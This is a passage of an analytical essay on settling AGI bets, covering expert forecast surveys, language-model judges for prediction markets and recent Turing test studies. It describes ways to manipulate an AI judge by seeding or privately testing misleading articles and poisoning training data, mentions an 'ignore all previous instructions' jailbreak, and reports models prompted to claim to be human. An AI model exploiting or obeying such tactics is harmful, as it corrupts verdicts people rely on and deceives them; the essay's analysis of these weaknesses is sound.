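The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose a respondent gives a 51% chance to rapid progress so unmistakable that every panelist will choose it, and a 49% chance to no progress, in which case no panelist will. The expected share of panelists choosing rapid progress is 0.51 × 100% + 0.49 × 0% = 51%, though she knows the share can only be 0% or 100%. The median is 100%, because that outcome is more likely than not.

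Her best answer depends on how the institute scores it:

| Her answer | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2,499 | 49.98 |
| 100% | 4,900 | 49.00 |

She should give the expected share under squared error and the median under absolute error. Murphy and colleagues list squared error as the rule for single-number forecasts, so the better answer is 51%, which in this example is also her probability of rapid progress. The institute's original wording would therefore have been roughly right if every respondent had expected a unanimous, correct panel and had worked out the best answer under the scoring rule.

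A unanimous panel is unlikely, given how much experts disagree about AI today. To simplify, treat slow and moderate progress as a single outcome, "not rapid". The expected share is then

expected share = P(rapid) × share choosing "rapid" if it is rapid + P(not rapid) × share choosing "rapid" if it isn't

Very different beliefs can produce an answer of 23%:

| Share choosing "rapid" if it is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't | Respondent's chance of rapid progress |
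|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 70% | 5% | 28% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 80% | 20% | 5% |
| 90% | 23% | 0% |

The respondent in the last row is certain that progress won't be rapid. She enters 23% because she expects almost a quarter of her colleagues to judge it rapid.

The blogger titotal, who took up the criticism and published a full analysis in December, separated three questions that respondents could easily confuse: how likely progress is to be rapid, how likely "rapid" is to be the panel's most common answer, and what share of panelists will choose "rapid". The answers can differ widely. A respondent who is sure that about 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and most of the others will choose "moderate" should answer about 0% to the second question and 23% to the third.

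In the discussion under Yarrow's post, a LEAP forecaster said they had mistaken the percentage for the chance that a scenario would win the most votes. Others may have made the same mistake, because they had to read long descriptions of three possible worlds before answering. The institute had already dropped a question about AI in schools from its analysis because respondents read it in opposite ways.

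By early December, the institute had corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. This describes the question accurately, but we still can't tell which question each respondent had in mind. That month, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) still repeated the old version on his blog, writing that the average expert saw "only a 23% chance".

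### What "slow" can mean

Yarrow also objected that the slow scenario is already ambitious. In that scenario, by 2030, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher, and AI can do half of all eight-hour freelance programming jobs. Respondents had no slower option. Yarrow worried that calling such a world "slow" would lead them to expect more progress.

One of the report's authors replied that the panel only has to choose the closest match, so even complete stagnation would count as slow. He added that some respondents took the opposite view from Yarrow and thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Both sides therefore had evidence that people can read the same description and imagine very different AI systems.

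The reply shows how the question can resolve if progress disappoints, but it makes the verdict less informative. If most panelists choose "slow" in 2030, a reader won't know whether AI met that description or fell far short of it. A fourth option for less progress than any of the three scenarios would easily fix this.

### Why ask about the panel at all

The institute could have avoided the confusion by asking each expert how likely rapid progress was. Its researchers reasonably objected that nobody could have scored the answers. Anyone can count the votes in 2030, even if people still disagree about whether progress has been rapid. Murphy and colleagues even classify the question the institute did ask as having a "ground truth", their term for questions that published data can settle.

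Ezra Karger, one of the authors, also argued that asking people to predict the panel's verdict can separate their own views from the group's. He imagined a stubborn expert, Bob, who will say that progress is rapid no matter what happens. Bob's own verdict is useless, but he may still know what his colleagues will say, and researchers can reward him for predicting it correctly.

That is a good reason to include the question, but it only weakly supports asking it alone. Without Bob's own probability, a reader can't tell whether he expects rapid progress or just expects his colleagues to call it rapid. titotal suggested asking for both, along with the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid. The institute could score the predictions about the panel but not the personal opinion.

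It already does this with another broad question. In the same survey, panelists gave probabilities that AI would be as important by 2040 as credit cards, electricity or agriculture. Murphy and colleagues called this "inherently subjective" and said they would never resolve it, offering ten $200 prizes for thoughtful explanations instead.

Vote shares work better when readers want to know how opinion is spread. LEAP panelists also predicted what share of experts will regard hallucination, the tendency of AI to make things up, as a serious limitation at the end of 2030. An answer of 40% is easy to understand because the question is about how common an opinion will be.

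### Scoring forecasters against one another

The author who replied to Yarrow defended the scenario question as an appeal to "intersubjective resolution", which uses a group's judgment in place of an observed outcome. He cited Witkowski and colleagues (2017) and Karger and colleagues (2021), and said both depend on the wisdom of crowds.

Witkowski and colleagues proposed scoring a forecast against a stand-in for the outcome, such as the crowd's average forecast, so that forecasters don't have to wait years for a result. Karger and colleagues developed reciprocal scoring, which rewards a forecaster for predicting the median forecast of a separate group of skilled forecasters. The forecaster can't see the other group's forecasts, so if she believes its members are careful and well informed, her best guess at their median is her own careful estimate of the truth.

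The mathematics is the same for both. Let r be her report and m the number against which the researchers score it. If the penalty is the squared difference, then

expected penalty = (r − expected value of m)² + variance of m

Her report can't change the variance, so she does best by reporting the value she expects m to have. That value is her honest probability only if she expects the others, on average, to agree with her.

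Suppose a forecaster has noticed something important about AI that others have missed. She puts the chance of rapid progress at 60% but expects the other group's median to be 30%. Reporting 60% would add (0.6 − 0.3)² = 0.09 to her expected penalty, so she should report 30% and keep her discovery to herself. Forecasters might also converge on an answer everyone has heard, such as a date from the head of a famous AI company, even if few of them believe it.

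These are serious weaknesses if experts have private insights, but the method may still be better than no scoring. Murphy and colleagues report that Karger and colleagues found that similar combined forecasts proved accurate. The institute is testing several methods of this kind and had not chosen one when it published the first results. No questions in the first three surveys used these methods.

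The vote in 2030 has an advantage over reciprocal scoring because the panelists will have seen what happened. If AI has made scientists' work a hundred times faster by then, someone who foresaw it in 2025 can expect her colleagues to have noticed. With reciprocal scoring, she has to match what other people believe before they have seen the evidence.

### When more than half the panel says "AGI"

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI differently in its April and May 2026 survey. Respondents gave the probability that more than 50% of LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year they expected this to happen if it does (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

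The panel has to apply LEAP's definition of AGI, which compares a system with professionals at the 90th percentile. The full question also requires the system to be commercially available and to meet that standard in every mainly non-physical occupation. A footnote in the institute's summary instead describes AGI as a system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. A panelist who remembered the footnote would apply a stricter standard than one who read the full question.

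The 50% threshold removes the confusion between shares and probabilities. The respondent who sees a 51% chance of a unanimous yes, and otherwise expects a unanimous no, can answer 51%. But her forecast still depends on both what AI will do and what the panel will say. She might give a late date because she expects slow progress, or because she expects her colleagues to take years to admit that the definition has been met.

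The experts' median probability that a majority will agree before 2100 was 80%, and their median year for that agreement, if it happens, was 2050. Lee contrasted this date with "AGI 2027", but it is the date of a vote and assumes that the vote eventually succeeds. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't, the probability of a majority by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The same calculation gives about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. These figures are approximate because the expert with the median probability may not be the one with the median date.

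The same survey gives some reason to think the experts underestimated the pace of progress. They also forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that an AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, the research organization METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

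A panel's majority is still a more reliable judge than one person. In a forecasting tournament that ended in 2022, the institute asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 20.5% chance by 2050 and a 74.8% chance by 2100. They had to predict how one man would use the term, whereas LEAP respondents can expect some of their fellow panelists' quirks to cancel out. Murphy and colleagues also found only small differences between the forecasts of LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, which suggests that a modest change in the mix might not matter much. But people who make similar forecasts in 2025 could still disagree about a real system in 2030.

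The scenarios are also still in use. In its next survey, which ran in May and June, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters about disasters caused by AI and had them assume particular scenarios for AI progress (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). Comparing the answers across scenarios gives an idea of how much risk the experts attribute to rapid progress. To score such a forecast, somebody has to decide which scenario came about and whether the disaster happened.

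If a panel like this publishes its votes, Ruth and Owen could use it for almost nothing instead of paying to hire experts themselves. They would have to agree in advance on the definition, the date of the vote and what to do if the panel has closed. With a threshold, a single panelist might decide who gets all the money, but they could avoid this by splitting the pot according to the vote. If each of them put in $1,000, a 60% share for "AGI exists" would give Ruth $1,200 and Owen $800. With 300 panelists, one changed vote would move less than $7.

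## The case for a language model as judge

A panel may disband before 2030, and its members may change their minds about what "AGI" means. Ruth and Owen could instead use a language model as the judge and store it on a disk. They would choose the model in 2026, write the exact prompt it will receive in 2030 and agree to pay according to its answer.

a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets* sets out this proposal for real-money markets. Its author, Andrew Hall, is a political economist at Stanford who works with the research lab of a16z, a venture capital firm. Under his plan, whoever opens a market names a dated version of a model, its prompt and the sources it may consult. The market records these choices on a blockchain, a public ledger that is very hard to alter later. Traders who dislike the judge can stay away. When the market closes, the model runs and its answer decides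 who gets paid.

An investor in blockchain companies gains when people find new uses for blockchains, but researchers without that stake are also interested in AI judges. In January 2025, Ozzie Gooen, who studies forecasting at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, published an early exploration of using AI to resolve forecasting questions. Ruth and Owen could email each other the prompt, so they wouldn't need a blockchain.

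A model is cheap enough to judge thousands of questions, and it applies the same prompt to all of them. Nobody can bribe it after the bet. Traders can also test it before they bet on hundreds of invented cases, which few human judges would agree to read. Ruth could write an imaginary news report from 2030 about a system that writes excellent software but needs a person to check its work, and run the judge on it 20 times. If it answers NO 18 times, she knows before she bets that its rulings fit Owen's idea of AGI.

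Rehearsals let a forecaster estimate the judge's error rates for the earlier P(YES) formula instead of guessing them. Hall writes that the model "doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable". A judge with an odd view of AGI is still usable if everyone can find out what that view is.

### Running the judge twice

The same model can give different answers to the same prompt, as Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* pointed out in reply to Hall. Chips do thousands of a model's calculations at once, and small variations in the order of those calculations can add up to a different answer. Someone who lost a bet could therefore get a ruling in their favor by rerunning the judge.

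Some models are more consistent than others when asked the same question repeatedly. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, ran five models three times each on 259 disputed questions from Polymarket. Alibaba's Qwen Max gave the same answer all three times on 96% of them, but OpenAI's GPT-4o did so on only 64%. The models were searching the web, so some of the variation may have come from the search results.

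To make a model's answers repeatable, a company called EigenAI uses identical chips and makes them do the calculations in a fixed order, according to Bankless. EigenAI reported identical results in all 10,000 of its test runs. Repeatable answers let anyone check that the judge gave the published verdict, but they can also hide a close call, because a slight change to the prompt might still reverse the verdict.

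Ruth and Owen could agree to run the judge 21 times and take the majority answer. If each run has a 70% chance of YES, a single run gives NO 30% of the time, but the majority answer is NO only about 3% of the time. If the runs split almost evenly, they could divide the pot.

### 1,499 questions from the news

Consistent verdicts can still be wrong. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) tested accuracy on 1,499 questions that AI agents had also written. The questions were about the last months of 2025, such as whether New Zealand would recognize Palestine. The agents drafted 14,073 questions from 2,500 news articles and company forecasts. Other agents kept only those they rated "great" for both quality and clarity and thought an agent could "very certainly" resolve, and the researchers then removed duplicates.

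In January 2026, three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web and answered each question separately. They disagreed on 131 questions, which then went to a tiebreaker running on Anthropic's Opus 4.5.

An expert forecaster checked the results by carefully resolving 100 randomly chosen questions and found four errors: a wrong YES, a wrong NO and two questions that the system should have annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. At that rate, the judge's errors would barely affect a forecast, as would be true of errors from a good list of fixed criteria.

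The agents had most trouble with databases and with events that nobody would report. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five people or organizations connected with Venezuela to its sanctions list. The Gemini agents got it wrong because they took a lack of search results as evidence that the Treasury hadn't done so. Many agents also struggle with search forms, pages that load data only after a click, and long PDFs.

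The results also depended on the model. When a question depended on what a government web page had shown before the deadline, Opus could find archived copies, while Gemini relied on the "last updated" date on the current page. Gemini's agents alone would also have annulled none of the 1,499 questions, even those that had no answer.

This is good evidence that models can resolve clear questions about the news, which would save a site like Metaculus a lot of work. It is much weaker evidence that they can judge whether AGI has arrived. The researchers sorted the questions into 12 topics, none of which was AI, and a question as vague as "AGI by 2030" should have failed the test for clarity. The expert could usually mark the agents' answers by looking up a fact, but would have to choose a definition of AGI before marking a verdict on it.

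### When people agree on the facts

The disputes that Wen and colleagues studied are closer to Ruth and Owen's problem. Polymarket settles disputed questions by a vote among holders of UMA, a cryptocurrency token. The researchers told the models to use only information from before each vote. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with the voters most often, on 89.6% of the questions, and the lowest rate among the models was 71.4%. The voters may themselves have been wrong, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean better judgment.

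In one famous dispute, traders bet more than $200 million on whether President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine would wear a suit before July 2025. He then wore a dark jacket, shirt and trousers to a NATO summit. People who had seen the same photographs disagreed about whether this was a suit, and the token holders decided that it wasn't.

Traders could have shown a model pictures of other jackets before they bet and learned roughly what it would count as a suit, though its definition might have been no better. This is the best argument for using a model to judge AGI, since it doesn't require the model to know what "AGI" truly means.

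### Manifold's AI-managed market

Manifold has tried giving an AI more power than Hall proposes by letting it manage the whole *AI Singularity (props)* market. Traders can suggest a new option, ask what an option means or submit evidence that one should resolve. The AI searches the web and X, then adds the option, rewrites the criteria or checks the resolution. Anyone who requests a resolution in bad faith gets a one-week block.

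When a trader asked what "announcing AGI" meant, the AI replied that the company must make an explicit claim through its official channels, using its own definition of AGI. Anyone can check most such claims, but the market now depends on what the companies say about their own products. Traders could also disagree about whether a statement such as Greg Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" counts.

The AI made one option less clear. It wrote that an international agreement to restrict AI research would count if at least two of eight major powers signed it. In the same reply, it changed the option's title to require both the United States and China. A treaty between France and Britain would satisfy the description but not the title. The AI left ambiguous cases on this option to Manifold's human moderators.

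The AI in this market can change the criteria after people have bet, so traders can't test in advance how it will rule, as they could with Hall's locked judge.

### Using a 2026 model in 2030

A locked judge has to remain available until the bet is settled. Companies retire old models, and if a model runs only on its maker's computers, Ruth and Owen can't keep a copy. They could agree to use its successor, but their rehearsals with the old model would be little guide to how the new one would rule.

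An old model may also misread the evidence. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, gave three models articles about questions from the prediction market Kalshi. One question was whether the S&P 500 would rise above 6,699.99 points before 2026. It did, but the only articles found for that question were forecasts from 2023 and 2024. All three models answered NO, although the forecasts couldn't establish the answer. A model from 2026 might make similar mistakes when judging news about AI systems that didn't exist when it was trained.

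The model's age could also be an advantage, because a model from 2026 reflects some of the ways people used "AGI" when Ruth and Owen made their bet, and its use of the term won't shift over the next four years as Owen's might. But it has no record of what the two of them meant unless they put that in the prompt.

### Writing for the judge

Someone who can't bribe a language model can still try to influence what it reads. Hall cites a market on territory in Ukraine that relied on an online map, which someone allegedly edited to change the result. He recommends using many independent sources, because planting a story in several major newspapers is expensive. An attacker could also try to put misleading text into a model's training data, but would have to do so long before the bet.

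A company can fill the web with sincere articles that call its product AGI, and a language model judge may treat the repetition as agreement among experts, even if nobody plants a false story.

Rehearsals make this worse, because a cheat can use them too. If Owen has a copy of the judge, he can privately test a thousand versions of a skeptical article and publish the one that most often produces a NO. He couldn't practice on a human panel this way. Ruth and Owen could limit the judge to a few sources they both trust, but those sources might have closed by 2030.

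### Asking a model about its maker

A model has no money at stake, which Hall argues makes it neutral, but its maker may have a great deal at stake, as OpenAI did under its contract with Microsoft. A company might train its models to describe AGI in the company's own terms, which would favor its own systems even if it never tried to rig a particular bet. A rival's model might be biased the other way.

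None of these studies tested whether models favor their makers. Ruth and Owen could easily test this by describing an imaginary system to the judge, saying in one version that OpenAI built it and in another that Google did, and comparing the verdicts. If the name makes a difference, they could remove company names from the evidence, although a judge that searches the web would soon find them.

### Several models from different makers

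Using three models should reduce the influence of any one company. It should also improve accuracy, but only if the models make different mistakes. Kota tested this on 1,189 Kalshi questions with models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta. The best single model was right 82.4% of the time, and the majority was right 82.9% of the time. If three models that were each right 82% of the time made independent errors, their majority would be right about 91% of the time (3 × 0.82² − 2 × 0.82³, from the earlier formula). When DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's was also wrong in 77% of cases.

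Vass, Ward and Zintus-art (2025) warned in *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* that models increasingly learn from the same data and may share its biases. Three models judging whether AGI has been reached might agree because they all learned the same popular definition.

Letting the models see one another's reasoning lowered accuracy to 76.1%. Kota blames persuasive but mistaken arguments. However, the models changed only 88 answers after the discussion, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, so most of the drop must have some other cause.

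The models in this test are well behind today's best, so newer ones would probably score higher. It is harder to say whether their errors would overlap less.

Ruth and Owen could each keep a copy of a model with open weights, meaning files that anyone can download, and still use it if its developer withdrew it. A digital fingerprint of the files would show whether anyone had altered them. Using an open model sacrificed little accuracy in these tests, since Kota's best single judge was DeepSeek's model, whose files are public. To reproduce a verdict exactly in 2030 by EigenAI's method, Ruth and Owen would also need the right software and the same type of chip.

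### Appeals to a person

Kota proposes letting the models settle only the questions on which they agree and are confident, and sending the rest to people. The percentages show how often the majority was right:

| | Higher confidence | Lower confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **All three models agree** | 97.9% of 563 questions | 75.4% of 415 |
| **Two against one** | 56.5% of 46 | 58.2% of 165 |

This would settle 47% of the questions automatically with few errors. A question about AGI seems likely to be among the other 53%, because a claim of AGI is more like a company announcement than a sports result. Accuracy was only 58% on the 50 questions about companies, compared with 92.9% on sports.

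Ruth and Owen could let the loser appeal to a person, and discourage hopeless appeals by charging $200 for one that fails. But this would weaken the main arguments for using a model, because Ruth and Owen would have to predict how a person would rule, and that person could be open to influence.

Ruth and Owen could still use a model now to improve their terms, whoever judges the bet. Asking it whether the wording is clear may not help much. When Wen and colleagues gave models the rules of 1,098 markets, half of which had led to disputes, the best model identified the disputed ones with only 57% accuracy. It should be more useful to write a dozen imaginary reports from 2030 and run the model several times on each. Where its answers on a report differ, they could decide which result they want and add it to the terms.

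## Does the result depend on who judges? Turing tests that have been held

Supporters of fixed protocols think the choice of judges hardly matters once the rules set the length of the interviews, the number of judges and the pass mark, because any sensible group of judges should then reach the same result. Supporters of discretion reply that a trusting judge and a suspicious one can follow the same rules and reach opposite verdicts, so whoever picks the judges largely decides the result.

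Researchers have held Turing tests with students, paid strangers, friends and other AI systems as judges, but nobody has asked several sets of judges the same AGI question.

### Eugene Goostman at the Royal Society

In June 2014, the University of Reading held a two-day Turing test at the Royal Society in London. Judges had five minutes to question a hidden program and a hidden person side by side. The judges included the actor Robert Llewellyn, who had played a robot in a television comedy, and a member of the House of Lords. A program called Eugene Goostman posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine and passed for human in 10 of 30 tests, or 33%. The organizers declared that it had passed the Turing test because it exceeded the 30% mark they had set.

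The 30% mark comes from a forecast by Turing, who never offered it as a pass mark. Thirty tests are also too few to show whether Goostman reaches it. Judges were mistaken in ten of the tests, or 33%, and the 95% interval around that rate runs from about 19% to 51%. If two of those ten verdicts had gone the other way, the rate would have been 27%. Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 and Other LLMs in the Turing Test*, rejects the claim that Goostman reached Turing's figure.

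Kurzweil refused to count the result as a win because the conversations were short and judges will excuse a lot of strange answers from a child writing in his second language. He also tried the chatbot and found that it repeated itself and lost track of the conversation. Under the rules of his bet with Kapor, Goostman would have faced two-hour interviews. Even if each judge had a one-in-three chance of taking it for human after that long, it would have had only a 26% chance of convincing at least two of the three.

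Marcus argues in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test* that such victories show the test measures human gullibility. But the 2014 event is consistent with both sides of the argument over whether the result depends on who judges. The same judges would probably have recognized Goostman as a chatbot in longer interviews, and people who knew how chatbots fail might have done so in five minutes.

### GPT-4.5 against real people

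*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports a much larger experiment. The researchers recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight games, four as the interrogator and four as the person questioned alongside the AI. The interrogator chatted with a person and an AI on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human. The researchers analyzed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

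The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, its older GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B or ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. A basic prompt told the language models that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that they were human. It also gave them the game's instructions and some recent news. For some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa got a longer "persona" prompt, which told them to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture.

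The percentages show how often interrogators chose the AI as the human:

| AI system | Student judges | Online judges |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.5, persona prompt** | 69% | 76% |
| **LLaMa, persona prompt** | 45% | 65% |
| **LLaMa, basic prompt** | 26% | 47% |
| **GPT-4.5, basic prompt** | 28% | 42% |
| **ELIZA** | 18% | 27% |
| **GPT-4o, basic prompt** | 17% | 25% |

Across both groups, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real person in 73% of its games. They weren't just guessing, because then they would have picked ELIZA about half the time.

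A machine can seem more human than a person because interrogators compare both with their own idea of how people and machines write. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude. Jones and Bergen suggest that the people competing against GPT-4.5 might have matched it if they had received the same instruction to play an introverted 19-year-old. Coaching only the machine therefore gives it an advantage, regardless of who judges.

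The 50% mark makes sense here because every game has one person and one machine. Giunti argues that in a two-player test, where the judge talks to a single candidate, the machine should have to pass for human as often as real people do. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an earlier two-player test of GPT-4, judges judged the model human in 49.7% of games and real people human in 66%. GPT-4 easily beat the mark used for Goostman, but it just missed 50% and fell well short of the human rate.

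### Students were harder to fool

Every system did worse when students judged it than when online workers did. Under Jones and Bergen's rule, a machine passes if its win rate isn't significantly below 50%. With the basic prompt, both GPT-4.5 and LLaMa passed with the online workers but failed with the students. The time limit and the pass rule were the same for both groups, so the supporters of discretion seem to be at least partly right.

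However, the choice of judges changed only the close results. GPT-4.5 with the persona passed with both groups, and GPT-4o and ELIZA failed with both. The pass rule also matters. With the basic prompt, GPT-4.5 won 32 of 76 games against online workers, which counts as a pass because the sample is too small to rule out a true rate of 50%. If the rule had required winning more than half the games, it would have failed with both groups.

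A bettor can still have a lot of money at stake in a close case. If judges in the Kurzweil–Kapor wager took a machine for human as often as these two groups took LLaMa with the persona, the machine's chance of convincing at least two of three judges would be about 43% at the students' rate and 71% at the online workers' rate.

The students may not have been better judges, though. Students also played the human foils in their games, so a judge could ask about campus lunch spots or the latest slang and recognize a good answer. Online workers had less in common with their foils. The experiment changed the judges and the foils together, along with a few details in the prompts, so it can't show how much of the gap came from judging skill.

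Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots reliably predicted interrogators' accuracy across both groups. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or tried a "jailbreak", such as telling the candidate to ignore all previous instructions. Few people tried these tactics, and those who did may have been better interrogators anyway. Small talk appeared in 61% of games, and only 12% included a test of knowledge or reasoning.

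### What prompts and longer games change

GPT-4.5's win rate depended more on its prompt than on whether the judges were students or online workers. Prompting it to adopt a persona raised the rate from 36% to 73%. With the persona, the rate was only about six percentage points higher when online workers judged than when students did. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models could appear humanlike but were less able to work out for themselves how to do so.

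To test the effect of length, Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games on Prolific, each lasting 15 minutes. LLaMa with the persona won 56% of its games, compared with 65% in the five-minute version. With about 150 games in each group, this drop could easily be chance. GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so they used GPT-5, which won 59%. That is well below GPT-4.5's 76% with online workers, but the model and the time limit both changed, so longer questioning may not have caused the drop.

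Temtsin and colleagues got a very different result in games with no time limit. They tested GPT-4 Turbo in a three-player game that followed Turing's instructions closely, and used a game between a man and a woman as the benchmark. All but one participant identified the machine.

The model used is a more likely explanation for the result than the longer games, which averaged about 14 minutes, close to the 15 minutes in which GPT-5 and LLaMa passed. GPT-4 Turbo came out before GPT-4o, which won only about a fifth of its five-minute games with a basic prompt. The two research teams also used different prompts, participants and instructions, and any of these could have contributed.

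### An hour in Finnish

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected a newer model to fail. They tested ChatGPT 5.2 in May 2026 with 36 people in Finland, where everyday speech differs a lot from the written language and models have less text to learn from. Participants both judged and answered questions in the same session. Each judge sent a question to a person and the model, compared the answers and repeated this at least three times. Games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes.

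At the end, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. The researchers had said in advance that the model would pass if the judges did no better than chance, so it passed. With so few judges, though, a group that is normally right two-thirds of the time could have produced this result.

The length of these games is also a little misleading, because the median judge asked only five questions. A judge in a two-hour interview for the Kurzweil–Kapor wager could ask many more, but the two-hour rule doesn't specify how many.

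Some Finnish judges did badly because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. They relied on this clue in 23 rounds and were right in only two. In most of the others, the model had written the colloquial answer. Judges did better when they asked about memories, feelings and tastes, or looked for known weaknesses of language models. Language had been the best clue in earlier games where people imitated other people, so experience with those games would have made a judge worse at this one.

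Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and asked it to write its own prompt, rather than writing a character for it. The resulting prompt included instructions to be brief, forget details and avoid sounding like a textbook. The researchers added an instruction to match the length of the human's answer, which removed length as a clue. GPT-4.5 had needed a human-written character to pass reliably, so newer models may need less help, though the two tests differ in many other ways.

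A specialist can sometimes find gaps that ordinary judges would miss. In *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?* (Segersven and Arminen, 2025), the judges came from the rock-climbing world. The model knew the facts and the slang but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. But in Jones and Bergen's games, questions about human experiences were among the least useful. A climber knows in detail what an answer about fear on a rock face should sound like, while a stranger asking about being in love may accept any fluent reply.

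### The tests compared

| Test | Length | Judges and rewards | Human foil | AI | Pass rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Royal Society, 2014** | 5 minutes | Public figures and others; no known prize for accuracy | A hidden person | Eugene Goostman | Fool at least 30% | Declared a pass at 33% |
| **Turing's instructions, 2025** | No limit; about 14 minutes on average | Study participants; no known prize for accuracy | Another participant | GPT-4 Turbo | Fool judges as often as in the man-and-woman game | Failed; all but one participant spotted it |
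| **San Diego and Prolific** | Up to 5 minutes | Students for course credit and paid online workers | Another member of the same group | GPT-4.5 with persona | Not significantly below 50% | Passed at 73% |
| **Prolific, longer version** | 15 minutes | Paid online workers | Another online worker | GPT-5 with persona | Not significantly below 50% | Passed at 59% |
| **Finland, 2026** | 30 to 100 minutes | Volunteers; raffle for gift cards | Another volunteer | ChatGPT 5.2 with its own prompt | Judges no better than chance | Passed; 17 right, 16 wrong, 3 undecided |

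No two rows in the table differ only in the judges, so we can't tell from it how much judge skill matters. Longer tests aren't necessarily harder. A model passed the test with the longest games, while an older model clearly failed one with much shorter games.

None of the tests in the table used judges who were experts on chatbots and won cash for every correct answer, either. Jones and Bergen list expert judges, rewards, practice with feedback and tests of an hour or more as ideas for future work. Marcus may therefore be right that a machine that fools many people briefly couldn't fool a trained judge for hours. The Finnish result makes the "for hours" part less convincing, but those judges had no training. All of the models tested are also much weaker than GPT-6 Astra, so a failure by one of them is weak evidence of what a machine could do in 2029.

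### The same conversations with different judges

A fairer way to compare judges is to give them identical conversations. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games and asked which conversation in each pair had a human on both sides. The original interrogators had judged 55% of these pairs correctly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 judged 78% correctly, and GPTZero, a commercial program for detecting AI-written text, judged 89% correctly when it read only the candidates' messages.

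The length, models, prompts and human foils are the same for every judge, so this is strong evidence that the choice of judge can change the result. The prompt still mattered a great deal:

| Judge | Correct when the AI had no persona | Correct when it had a persona |
|---|---|---|
| **Original interrogators** | 69% | 40% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 93% | 58% |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 96% | 59% |

Replacing the interrogators with Claude raised accuracy by 27 points without the persona and 19 points with it. Adding the persona lowered the interrogators' accuracy by 29 points and Claude's by 37. The table probably exaggerates the persona's effect somewhat, because GPT-4o, one of the easier systems to spot, was tested only without one. GPTZero's accuracy hardly changed with the persona. It spotted ELIZA only 59% of the time, while Claude and GPT-5.5 spotted it every time, because GPTZero looks for statistical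 patterns in modern language models' text that ELIZA's text doesn't have.

The AI judges had some advantages. They read finished conversations without typing questions against a clock, and the best ones were released after the models they judged, so they may have seen similar text in training. People had already asked the questions, so the experiment measured how well the AI judges recognized revealing answers but not how well they could think of revealing questions, which a good judge in a live test also has to do.

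Other AI judges have done badly. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a Turing test with spoken conversations, people were right 73% of the time, while nine AI models averaged 45% and the best reached 63%. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a study in which seven chatbots identified only three AI participants in 98 tests. If Ruth and Owen's terms said only that "an AI" would judge a Turing test, the choice of AI could easily decide who won.

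The result also depends on how well the judges know the person being imitated. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, trained and prompted a small language model to answer as one volunteer, using ten years of private messages. Seven of the volunteer's friends and five strangers ranked the same set of real and imitated answers by how likely each was to be the volunteer's own. The friends put the real answer first more often than any imitation. The strangers preferred some of the imitations to the real answer, even though they had read a profile of the volunteer.

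Only 12 people judged, and they ranked single answers instead of holding a conversation. When Wellyanto and colleagues had friends and coworkers chat for up to ten minutes with one of the researchers and an AI imitating that researcher, 13 of 20 picked the real person, too few to distinguish from guessing. Imitating a particular person is also harder than simply passing as human, so these results don't carry over directly to an ordinary Turing test. They do support the rule in Kurzweil and Kapor's wager that judges shouldn't know the human foils.

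### Questions that a model won't answer

A judge can also expose a capable machine by asking for something its makers have trained it to refuse, such as a cruel joke or instructions for making a weapon. *How Well Can LLMs Echo Us?* (2024) notes that honesty training can also give a model away if the judge asks whether it is an AI. Interrogators asked this in 19% of Jones and Bergen's games, but a prompt can tell the model to say it is human, as the one ChatGPT 5.2 wrote for the Finnish test did. Dangerous requests are harder to handle, because companies train their models to refuse them whatever the prompt says.

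Suppose 30% of judges know a request that always exposes a model, and the model fools the other judges 73% of the time, the rate GPT-4.5 achieved with its persona. Its win rate would be 0.7 × 0.73, or about 51%. If 60% of judges knew the request, the win rate would drop to about 29%, even though the model's ability and the written rules had not changed.

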